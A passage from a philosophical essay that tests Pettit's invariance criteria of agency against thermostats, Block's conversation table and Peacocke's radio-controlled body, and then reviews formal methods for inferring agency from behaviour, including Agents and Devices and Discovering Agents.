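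Pettit excludes the sunflower because it responds to one kind of variation in one way. The thermostat's responses are hardly more varied, so the 2014 diagnosis, unlike the 2009 one, fits his treatment of the sunflower. The thermostat falls short because it has almost no flexibility in how it pursues its goal. Having a fixed goal doesn't disqualify it, since Pettit's 2023 paper allows an agent's goals to be fixed or flexible.

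### Purpose as control by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, the founders of cybernetics, counted some machines as purposeful while deliberately ignoring their internal structure. They proposed to study any object, living or not, only by how its output relates to its input. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

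Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They admitted that this definition was vague, but used examples to show that it still excludes some machines. A clock runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards a final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but hitting a target isn't intrinsic to how a gun works, since someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful. It works by negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next.

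"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't discuss thermostats, but a heating-cooling system has the kind of control it describes, and is prone to one of the same faults. A machine that corrects too strongly can overshoot its goal, then overshoot in the other direction, in wider and wider swings. The paper compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, whose hands swing further and further as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. A radiator that stays hot long after it has switched off can carry a room past a target of 20 degrees for a similar reason.

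"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. The thermostat belongs with the amoeba, because it responds only to the present temperature.

Pettit's 2009 diagnosis concerns internal structure, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" deliberately ignores, so it is no objection to that paper's view. The paper also calls a torpedo purposeful without ascribing beliefs to it, so Pettit could accept that a thermostat seeks a goal and still deny that it is an agent. He can't easily base that denial on a lack of representations, because any machine controlled by negative feedback meets his undemanding standard for having them. He therefore needs the invariance conditions to exclude the thermostat.

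### Three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats. His paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that ascribing beliefs and wants to machines is sometimes correct if we do it conservatively. According to gigasquid's summary in *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), his thermostat has just three beliefs, that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

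The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy answered with this list. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle called the claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer. McCarthy's position is more careful than the anecdote suggests.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought such ascriptions were most useful for things whose structure we hardly know, and most straightforward, though not very useful, for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats.

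McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a computer program even when we have its complete code. For example, we may be unable to observe its present state directly, or a simulation of it may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs may also let us derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish. He noted that all six concern limits on what we can find out.

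These reasons are weak in the case of a bimetal strip. Anyone can remove the cover and see the strip's position. The statement that the heater comes on whenever the strip is colder than 19 degrees is as general as any statement about the thermostat's beliefs, and easier to check. This supports Pettit's view that we have no reason to cite the belief instead of the strip. McCarthy could accept that and still hold that the thermostat has the belief, since he doesn't think ascribing a belief must be useful to be legitimate.

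It is less clear that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate by McCarthy's own standard. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to close the window, put on a jumper, or answer "yes" if asked whether she's chilly. If a thermostat believes it, we expect only that the heater will come on. The two ascriptions don't seem to express the same information, as that standard requires. McCarthy would probably reply that the woman does these other things because she has further beliefs and desires. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X". But it is hard to see what remains of her belief once we set aside everything it does in combination with her other states.

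### Tying the device to one room

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes a similar complaint about the thermostat and then shows how an engineer could answer it. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention for more than a moment. "Going along with the gag", he first grants it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on. But the device has no concept of a boiler or of heat, so he removes those words from its beliefs. It can then believe only that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be less F it should do K.

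The letters are appropriate because nothing in the control mechanism makes its state a belief about warmth. We could attach the same mechanism to a different sensor and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or to other equipment to regulate the speed of a train.

Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Besides turning a boiler on and off, it can now choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

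Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. Information about Winnipeg in December doesn't help to fill a water tank, for instance. Eventually its states have only one sensible interpretation in practice, though Dennett insists that this is never so in principle. We then say it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, partly because we can't imagine another place where it would work.

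Dennett doesn't identify a point in this series at which the device becomes a believer. Specter of Reason's *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post on his view, says there is no "magic moment" when systems become real rational agents. He does think some things are not intentional systems at all. We could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. It will do exactly what we predict, but we already knew it would stay put, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

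The thermostat is more like the lectern than Dennett allows. It does respond to its surroundings, and an owner who has never seen inside it predicts it better by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. But once she knows about the strip, she learns nothing new from supposing this. Dennett describes the supposition as a crutch for people with limited mechanical aptitude. He replies that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact even if an engineer can do without it. That is true, but it is also an objective fact that a very simple mechanical description works just as well for the thermostat, whereas no description that simple works as well for the machine in Winnipeg.

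### The molecules in the strip

Pettit's 2009 diagnosis relies on the claim that a single mechanism realises the thermostat's pattern, which is false at the scale of particles. Like the molecules in the puddle, the atoms in the strip keep moving, so a slightly different arrangement of them realises "too cold" each time the strip touches the contact. If this variation were enough for internal invariance, the thermostat would pass the test.

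We can repair the criterion by requiring that no single simple mechanical kind coincide with the agential state. The thermostat then fails however many arrangements its atoms can take, because the strip touches the contact whenever the system is in its "too cold" state and at no other time. This is probably close to what Pettit meant by one simple mechanism.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) had proposed something similar for behaviour. He argues that we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only when they unify episodes that are otherwise disparate, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so there is no reason to mention a desire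 for food. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. Its situations may have nothing in common except that in each it can do something that will bring it food, or that they resemble situations where it can. Bennett includes resemblance because animals make mistakes. We then need the notion of getting food to describe what the animal is responding to.

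Bennett thinks that Dennett relies on this idea without making it a requirement. In *True Believers*, for example, Dennett points out that a stockbroker could order 500 shares with indefinitely many movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and that the market would respond in almost the same way. Bennett argues that requiring such variety of every intentional system would have saved Dennett "from skidding down to where the thermostats are".

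The repaired criterion still needs a limit on what counts as a simple kind, since we can give a single name to any collection of states. We could define a "glorp" as any neuronal state that realises the woman's belief that her cup is on the left, and glorps would coincide perfectly with the belief. To rule this out, the kind must be one that a mechanic or physiologist could pick out without first knowing what the system was representing. "The strip is touching the contact" easily meets this condition and "glorp" fails it, but there will be descriptions of every length between them.

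### A thermostat with three sensors

An invented device can put more pressure on the internal criterion. Suppose an engineer replaces the strip with three different sensors: another bimetal strip, a gas-filled bellows that shrinks as it cools, and a thermistor, which is a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. Each sensor closes its own switches when it gets colder than 19 degrees, and the wiring turns on the heater if at least two of the sensors have done so. (A second set of switches controls the cooler in the same way.)

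Each of the three sensors either registers cold or doesn't, so there are eight possible combinations. At least two sensors register cold in four of them, and these four are the realisers of "too cold". The sensors also work in relevantly different ways, so the example should satisfy Polger and Shapiro better than corkscrews of different colours do. If the bellows springs a leak, the room stays at 20 degrees. If each sensor independently misses the cold one time in ten, a system with one sensor fails 10 percent of the time, while one with three fails only 2.8 percent.

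It is very hard to believe that this makes the thermostat an agent. It does the same job as before, a little more reliably. It still can't do anything about a broken heater, and it will still freeze the room if an electrician swaps its wires. Dennett's complaint also still applies, because replacing its three sensors with float switches would turn it into a device for filling a tank.

According to the 2009 diagnosis, the ordinary thermostat has enough external invariance to be an agent and is excluded only because it has a single mechanism. The three-sensor thermostat has at least as much external invariance and does not depend on a single sensor, so it should qualify. If it is not an agent, having several realisers is not enough for agency, and the diagnosis is in doubt.

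A defender of the diagnosis might point out that the same current flows to the heater whichever sensors register the cold, and call this current the realiser of "too cold". But the current coincides with that state only because the system does just one thing when it is cold. The woman's belief about her cup, by contrast, can lead to many different actions, and no single signal to her muscles accompanies them all.

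A better reply uses the repaired criterion. "At least two of the three sensors have closed their switches" is a short description that mentions only switches and is true exactly when "too cold" is. If it counts as a simple mechanical kind, the three-sensor thermostat fails after all, however many realisers "too cold" has. With 101 sensors and a majority rule, "too cold" would have 2^100 realisers, but the description of what they share would be just as short.

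A short description of this kind is hard to find when a system has different sorts of evidence for the same thing and different uses for that information. In Dennett's enlarged thermostat, a bent strip, an image of shivering people, a spoken complaint and a fact about Winnipeg can all lead the system to represent the room as cold. These inputs have little in common mechanically, but each is a sign of a cold room. An engineer can produce this sort of internal variety by building a system that copes with more kinds of circumstances, but not by adding sensors that all do the same job.

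The 2014 diagnosis is therefore better supported. The thermostat does fail internally under the repaired criterion, but its mechanism is so simple largely because it has so little to cope with. This diagnosis still relies on intuition, as Pettit's verdict on the sunflower did.

### A line or a scale

The invariance test does not seem to draw a sharp line between appliances and agents. We can start with the bimetal strip in Dennett's series of machines and add the eye, the ear, the geography and the fuel buying one at a time, in stages as small as we like. Each stage lets the system cope with a few more circumstances and makes the shortest mechanical description of "too cold" a bit longer, but no single stage seems to turn an appliance into an agent. We could stipulate a minimum, such as two kinds of evidence and two kinds of action, but nothing in Pettit's argument favours that number over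 any other, and a thermostat that also had a light sensor and a motorised blind might then qualify.

Under this test, agency is therefore a matter of degree, but a thermostat may still have none. As Bennett remarks of his own condition, when something is a matter of degree, some things can still fall below the bottom of the scale. For example, wealth is a matter of degree, but a man who owns only a penny isn't even slightly rich.

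McCarthy and Dennett would place the thermostat at the lowest level of agency, while Bennett and Pettit would not count it as an agent. This disagreement is partly verbal, since all four could agree about what the device does. The sceptic who says that agents are theoretical fictions is right about the thermostat, because we can replace talk of its beliefs with one short sentence about a metal strip and lose no predictions. The machine in Winnipeg would be much harder for her to describe this way. Her description would have to cover the strip, shivering people, complaints, the calendar and the price of fuel, and she would have to extend it whenever the machine found another way to detect that the room was cold.

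## Inferring agency from limited observations

Anyone trying to tell whether an unfamiliar animal, machine or committee is an agent usually can't look inside it to see how it works, as an engineer can with a thermostat. They must judge from a few episodes of behaviour whether it would keep to its purposes in thousands of situations they will never see.

### Evidence of agency, or agency itself

Invariance could be evidence of agency, as a fever is evidence of infection. Or it could be what agency consists in, as having three sides is what makes a polygon a triangle. If we found a system that had every kind of invariance and still wasn't an agent, the constitutive claim would be false. The evidential claim could still be true, just as fever is evidence of infection even though it sometimes has other causes.

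Pettit's writings support both claims. In his 2023 paper, he infers from how a table-top robot adjusts to each bottle and cup that it registers their sizes and positions. Here flexible behaviour is evidence of something inside the robot. His argument about the concepts of purpose and representation is constitutive. He concludes that a state which doesn't respond to the evidence can't represent a cup, not just that it probably doesn't. His 2009 definition is also constitutive, and it covers possible behaviour, most of which nobody observes.

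The claims are compatible because they concern different things. An observer sees a sample, such as ten objects that the kitchen robot put in the bin. Pettit's definition requires a disposition that covers far more cases than anyone could try. The sample is evidence of the disposition, which, together with internal invariance, is supposed to constitute agency. So an observer can mistake a lucky or narrow sample for a disposition, or a real disposition for agency when something else is missing.

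### From a few trials to a disposition

Suppose the robot has succeeded in all ten trials, and that before the trials we considered every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the probability that its rate is at least 90 percent is now 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69 percent. It would take 28 successes in a row to raise that to 95 percent.

Even this calculation is too generous if all ten trials took place in the same tidy kitchen in daylight, because it assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations we care about. Trials on ten sunny mornings are weak evidence of how the robot would behave on a dim evening with a dog in the way. Ten varied trials are better evidence than ten repeats. The robot's builder could have given it a separate instruction for each of ten arrangements, but the observer is very unlikely to choose exactly those ten by chance.

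People usually infer agency from limited evidence. Heider and Simmel's 1944 film lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Two described birds, and nearly everyone else described people, often two men fighting over a woman. A second group of 36 was told to interpret the shapes as people, and they largely agreed that the large triangle was aggressive. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards and also mostly saw people, but agreed less about the story.

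The first group's answers are the most informative, because nobody had suggested that they see the shapes as people. They saw one sequence of movements once and could not vary anything. The film has no external invariance, because the large triangle would have followed the same path into a wall if someone had redrawn the door on the other side of the rectangle.

The viewers were right that purposes lay behind the movements, but those purposes belonged to the film-makers, who had moved the cut-out shapes between exposures. Chris Leong gives a similar example in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. A metal ball may seem to be an agent because someone is steering it with a magnet, but it isn't one on its own.

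The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie suggested an evolutionary reason for this readiness to see agents. Mistaking a boulder for a bear wastes a little time, but failing to notice a real bear may be fatal. If Guthrie is right, we tend to see agents where there are none, which is a reason to test our impressions of agency by experiment.

Better experiments won't settle every case. Pettit holds that a system must reach some threshold of robustness to be an agent, but admits that he can't say where it lies. An observer can learn more about a robot by running more trials, and she can reasonably demand more of them if the robot will look after a baby than if it is a toy. But she could know what the robot would do in every possible situation and still not know whether it was robust enough to be an agent, because "agent" is vague in this respect, as "heap" is.

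### Rival interpretations

The observer also needs to know which circumstances to vary, and that depends on what she takes the system to be doing. The kitchen robot's purpose may be to get fallen objects into the bin. Or its purpose may be to keep the floor clear, and it may represent the bin as a convenient place to put things. If she locks the bin and the robot leaves the spoon on the counter, it has failed at the first purpose but succeeded at the second.

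The observer needs an interpretation to design the trials, but she also needs the trials to choose an interpretation. In practice, she can start with several interpretations and look for situations in which they predict different behaviour, as we did by locking the bin.

Some interpretations are much harder to separate. Suppose the woman who wanted coffee is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Let *p* be the probability she gives to rain, *b* the benefit of having the umbrella if it rains, and *c* the nuisance of carrying it if it doesn't. She takes it if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as saying that

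*p*/(1 − *p*) × *b*/*c* > 1.

One observer thinks she gives rain a probability of 1/5 and that *b* is eight times *c*. The left side is then 1/4 × 8, or 2. Another thinks she gives rain a probability of 1/3 and that *b* is four times *c*, so the left side is 1/2 × 4, which is also 2. Both predict she will take the umbrella. If the sky clears, dividing the odds of rain by four, the left side falls to 1/2 for both observers, and both predict she will leave it at home. New evidence about the weather multiplies the odds by the same factor on both interpretations, so it can never distinguish the two interpretations.

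Offering her a bet on rain helps only if we assume that money is worth as much to her on wet days as on dry ones. Pettit can also appeal to evidential reliability, which favours some representations over others. If the only forecast she read put the chance of rain at one in five, the observer who credits her with a probability of 1/5 has the better interpretation.

Pettit's definition allows more than one interpretation to fit, because a system's behaviour has to promote *some* set of purposes according to *some* set of representations. If two interpretations fitted equally well in every possible situation, the system would still be an agent, and only its purposes would be in doubt. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts that there can be several intentional views of the same human being, depending partly on the environment and on what the observer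 hopes to gain from the model.

The word "some" creates a risk when the record is short. An observer who may try any number of interpretations will eventually find one that fits whatever the system has done so far. That interpretation counts as evidence of agency only if it also predicts the system's behavior in trials that she didn't use to find it.

### A body controlled by radio

Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour might not settle whether it is an agent. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks human but has no brain. A distant computer, built by Martians, receives signals from the body's senses and moves its limbs by radio. The computer stores a list of what a typical human would do after every history of stimulation, so the body behaves as a person would in all circumstances.

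Peacocke's list raises a separate problem, so we can first suppose that the computer works much as a human brain does. The body then has as much external invariance as the woman at the table. If someone slides its cup to the left, its hand turns left. But the body seems to be a puppet, and if there is an agent, it is the computer or the computer and body together.

Jamming the radio would leave the body limp, just as cutting a person's spinal cord would leave most of her body limp. The important difference is that her brain is part of her, while the computer isn't part of the body. The body's behaviour alone doesn't reveal where the agent's boundary lies. Pettit's account covers this case with an added clause requiring an agent to be enduringly organized within itself. The body isn't, because the organization that produces its behaviour is elsewhere.

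### A table with an answer for everything

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies stored inside it. Its programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. After each remark by a judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. To an outsider, it seems to follow the discussion, remember what the judge told it and change its mind when it hears a good argument, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

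Nobody could build the table, because if the judge could make any of 10,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, it would need about 10^80 entries, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. But a constitutive claim has to hold in every possible case, so if invariance is all there is to agency, a table with the right invariance is an agent even if it is too large to build.

The table has plenty of external invariance, at least for an hour. It may also pass the internal test. Suppose the judge mentions that her cup is on the left, and the machine's later replies all fit the belief that it is. The entry behind each reply depends on everything said so far, so different conversations containing this remark use different entries. An astronomical number of entries can therefore realise the same apparent belief.

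The stricter criterion that excluded the three-sensor thermostat doesn't exclude the table either. No short mechanical description covers the entries that correspond to "the cup is on the left". They are strings of symbols stored in different places, and the only way to pick them out is to read the conversations and work out what the machine seemed to believe.

The table can't replace a lost entry. If someone erases a line, the machine has nothing to type when it reaches that point, whereas a mouse can go on turning the right way after its neurons have changed. A defender of the test might point to this difference, but a second copy of the table would remove it without giving the machine a mind.

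### Organised within itself

Pettit's clause easily excludes Peacocke's body, but it may not exclude the table. The table lasts and lies inside the machine, so the clause excludes the machine only if a table isn't the right kind of organisation.

Arguably, it doesn't. The woman's belief about her cup combines with her wish for coffee to produce one action and with her wish to keep her sleeve dry to produce another. A surgeon who altered whatever realises that belief would change many of her dispositions together, whereas an engineer who alters one line in the table leaves the other lines as they are, including those that express the same apparent belief. The replies fit together only because the programmers made sure they would, so the programmers did the thinking behind each reply.

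This demand would cause problems for Pettit if he made it too strong. If he required a separate internal state for each belief, he would side with Fodor against Dennett, and might rule out a brain in which many small processes together produced orderly behaviour. He could instead require only that the system produce its various responses from shared parts, without retrieving each one separately. A brain of the kind Dennett had in mind would meet that requirement, but the table wouldn't.

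With this clause, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them be an agent. The test was already not purely behavioural, though, because internal invariance concerns realisers. The clause is a bigger problem for the constitutive claim, because if Pettit needs it to exclude the table, then external and internal invariance aren't jointly sufficient for agency, and it also matters what produces them. The clause barely affects the evidential claim. No such table could exist, so anything that passes long and varied trials must be producing its behaviour in some more compact way.

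*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency, even though it may be misleading about what happens inside. The paper calls this circular and proposes a necessary condition on internal information processing. "Circular" seems too strong. A doctor who diagnoses infection from fever alone may be careless, but she isn't assuming what she wants to prove. The objection is fair against anyone who starts by treating behaviour as evidence of agency and, without noticing, ends up treating it as what agency is.

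*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further towards a structural definition. It lists five elements, including a standing intent and feedback that leads to revision. Under its definition, a system that lacks any of the five is not an agent, however capable it is.

### Why the pattern might be no accident

Pettit also argues from selection. Evolution, training or design can explain why a system shows a purposive-representational pattern, so the pattern is not an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the kind of accident this would exclude. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe and so reduce the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

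The argument helps an observer who has seen only a few trials. If she has watched the kitchen robot pick up ten objects and learns that engineers spent two years making it pick things up, she can reasonably expect it to pick up an eleventh.

It helps less with situations unlike those in which the selection took place. Suppose that engineers trained the robot in a kitchen where the bin always stood beside the fridge. The training would have equally rewarded a robot that took things to the bin and one that took them to the fridge. Either robot would be a product of selection, but the two would behave differently as soon as someone moved the bin. Rohin Shah makes a related point about AI systems in another comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. If the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour in the circumstances we have observed, he asks, why should we expect it to do so in very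 different ones? The post's author replied that a good intentional model should extend to new cases, but agreed that explaining why it would requires further assumptions about how the system works.

A history of selection doesn't help with the table, because its programmers designed every line. Such a history may not be necessary for agency either. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing by chance an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate would have all of his dispositions but no history of selection. If agency consists in invariance, the duplicate is an agent from its first moment, and a history of selection is only evidence that a system has the right dispositions.

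### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a formal way to infer agency from behavior. It treats every system as something that receives inputs and returns outputs, and compares two ways of describing it. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what is best for reaching it. The observer first gives each kind of description a probability of one half, then uses Bayes's rule to update on what the system does.

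The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specifies which way the triangle moves, given its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and square, with four possible moves for each, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic device descriptions. There are only four goal descriptions, one for each balloon. Both kinds of description allow for occasional errors.

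When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, its path is hundreds of millions of times more probable on the device hypothesis. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path favors the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The ratio rises to almost 100,000 to 1 when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away. That path is inefficient, but the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple set of reactions would be even less likely to get there.

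Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case of agency, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A neural network that picks strong Go moves without looking ahead is a much clearer case. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while its apparent goal of winning is easy to state. By the same reasoning, Block's table should score very highly as an agent.

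The method compares how well a goal and a mechanism explain what a system has actually done. The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one trial, the triangle heads towards one balloon and then turns towards another. If the observer assumes that agents never change goals, the evidence favors the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. If she allows for rare changes, it favors the agent hypothesis by hundreds of trillions to one.

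### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues object that the method relies only on actual behaviour, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that it works poorly when a system has only two options, since no description is much shorter than a record of which option it took. They define an agent instead as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects.

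Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

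The experimenter now changes the rules and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new ones. Heading left gives the mouse a better chance of reaching the cheese if the cheese is usually on the left, or if it stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that switches to heading left in both cases has adapted to what its actions do. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would be just as successful under the original rules, but it wouldn't switch.

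These experiments can also help distinguish between explanations of the mouse's behavior. A mouse that simply liked the right-hand square would respond to the change in the ice but not to the change in the cheese. To check whether the mouse values a square for its own sake, the experimenter can make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it valued its position only as a means to cheese.

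This is much closer to Pettit's external invariance than the comparison of goals with mechanisms, because it concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. It is also more demanding, since the system must adapt when the effects of its actions change, not only when its surroundings do. A thermostat copes with an open window, but Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent because it wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room. They add that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, because designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently. On this view, Pettit's selection argument may show that an agent was involved in making the thermostat without showing that the thermostat itself is an agent.

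The table would probably pass again. If the judge announces that from now on "yes" will mean "no", a sensible speaker adapts, so the table contains replies that use the new meaning.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof assumes that any agents present choose the best option in every situation and can respond to the experimenter's changes. Without such assumptions, the procedure can report agents that aren't there. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the result depends on how the modeller represents the system. The procedure finds an agent when the model of the mouse has separate variables for the rules that govern each event, but finds none in essentially the same model without those variables. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure, based on how accurately a goal predicts the system's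 behaviour.

Later papers disagree about whether to build on this work. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts Kenton and colleagues' definition to define "functional agency", which it distinguishes from anything to do with experience. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the 2024 measure gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

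This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. How well a model fits the observations depends on which model we choose, but once we have chosen it, the fit isn't a matter of opinion. The observer uses judgement in choosing the models, and that choice can decide the result, as it did when the triangle turned away from one balloon and headed for another.

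## Further conditions that others require of an agent

Pettit needs a condition on an agent's inner organisation, as well as invariance, to exclude Block's conversation table. Many philosophers would add further conditions. In his 2009 paper, Pettit considers whether an agent must also be made of the right material, have a particular inner architecture, have conscious experience, or be able to reason critically about its own attitudes. He rejects the first three conditions and accepts the fourth only for one class of agents.

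### The right material

The best-known argument that material matters comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. Searle thought that brains produce minds much as stomachs digest food, so a program doesn't want anything just because it reproduces the pattern of a mind. He allowed that Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, provided that it had the same causal powers as the brain's.

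The comparison supports Searle's view only if wanting is like digestion. A simulated calculation still produces real sums, even though a simulated storm produces no real water. The kitchen robot also does more than simulate tidying, since it puts a real spoon in a real bin. Searle still has to show that wanting the spoon in the bin requires something the robot lacks.

Pettit replies that when we ordinarily call something an agent, we presuppose nothing about its material or the processes inside it. The history of biology supports his claim about material. Aristotle believed the brain cooled the blood, but he could still be right about what his neighbours wanted.

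But a thing's hidden nature can matter even when speakers know nothing about it. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a liquid on another planet that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry wouldn't be water. If "agent" works like "water", the biology of the standard examples could rule out the robot, whatever speakers presuppose. If it works like "clock", which applies to anything that tells the time, then anything that functions as an agent counts as one.

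Imagining surprising discoveries gives us some idea of what we presuppose about agents. Suppose a surgeon found green jelly in your neighbour's skull, and the jelly did everything that neurons do. Few people would conclude that he had never wanted anything. But if she found that his limbs moved by remote control, as in Peacocke's example, most people would stop treating his body as an agent in its own right. It seems that we presuppose nothing about an agent's material, but do presuppose that the process producing its behaviour is inside it. Pettit's own clause about inner organisation covers this, but his claim that we presuppose nothing about process is too strong.

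### Inner architecture and conscious experience

Jerry Fodor argued that there are sentence-like structures in the head, partly because anyone who can think that the cup is to the left of the milk can also think that the milk is to the left of the cup. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and argued in 1988 that it occurs because the two thoughts consist of the same inner symbols in a different order.

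A defender of the invariance test can accept Fodor's explanation of human thought without making it a condition of agency. Systematicity shows up in what a creature would do, since a woman who can find the cup in one arrangement can find it in the other. If a creature did this without inner symbols, Fodor's explanation wouldn't apply to it, but we would have no reason to take back what we had said about its purposes.

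Another of Fodor's ideas could help Pettit. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Fodor pointed out that very simple organisms respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. People also respond to properties such as being a crumpled shirt. No law connects crumpled shirts with events in the eye, so a person has to infer from other features that something is a crumpled shirt. Fodor thought that this inference requires representation. His criterion would exclude the sunflower and the thermostat without relying on intuitions about how much variation is enough. The kitchen robot could pass, because it responds to spoons, and being a spoon is not a property that figures in laws of nature.

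The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. A vending machine that accepts a foreign coin of the right weight and width seems to respond to weight and width, not to money. But the machine has no second way to check the coin, whereas a robot that reaches for a picture of a spoon can detect its error.

In Searle's own argument about understanding, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy Chinese speakers, but he doesn't understand the symbols. Searle then imagined the room inside a robot, with a camera supplying some of the symbols and the man's answers moving the robot's limbs. The man still doesn't understand the symbols, and he doesn't know that he is moving a robot.

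The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and no single neuron in the woman's brain wants coffee either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. This may show that following a program isn't enough for understanding a language, but it is weaker evidence that the robot isn't after the spoon, because the man's ignorance of the spoon doesn't affect whether the robot would go round a chair to reach it.

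In 1990 Searle gave a more direct argument that desires depend on consciousness. A woman who has never heard of H2O can want something as water without wanting it as H2O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thought that only the way she consciously thinks of it, not her behaviour or her neurons, determines which way she wants it. On his view, then, an unconscious state is a desire only if it could become conscious.

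But Pettit's pattern includes possible behaviour, which can distinguish the two desires. If someone offers the thirsty woman a bottle labelled "H2O" and she puts it down and keeps looking for water, that is evidence of how she thinks of what she wants. There may be no such fine distinctions for the kitchen robot. Its purposes would then be coarser than hers, but it's not clear why they would be unreal.

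Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People found sentences about what the company intended or believed much more natural than sentences about it feeling upset or in pain. If they took intentions to require feelings, both kinds of sentence should have sounded odd to them. The result favours Pettit, but only weakly, because people may not mean the sentences about a company's intentions literally, just as they don't when they say that a car wants a new clutch.

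### Criticising one's own attitudes

Donald Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs. *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Nearly everyone would say the dog believes that the cat is in the oak.

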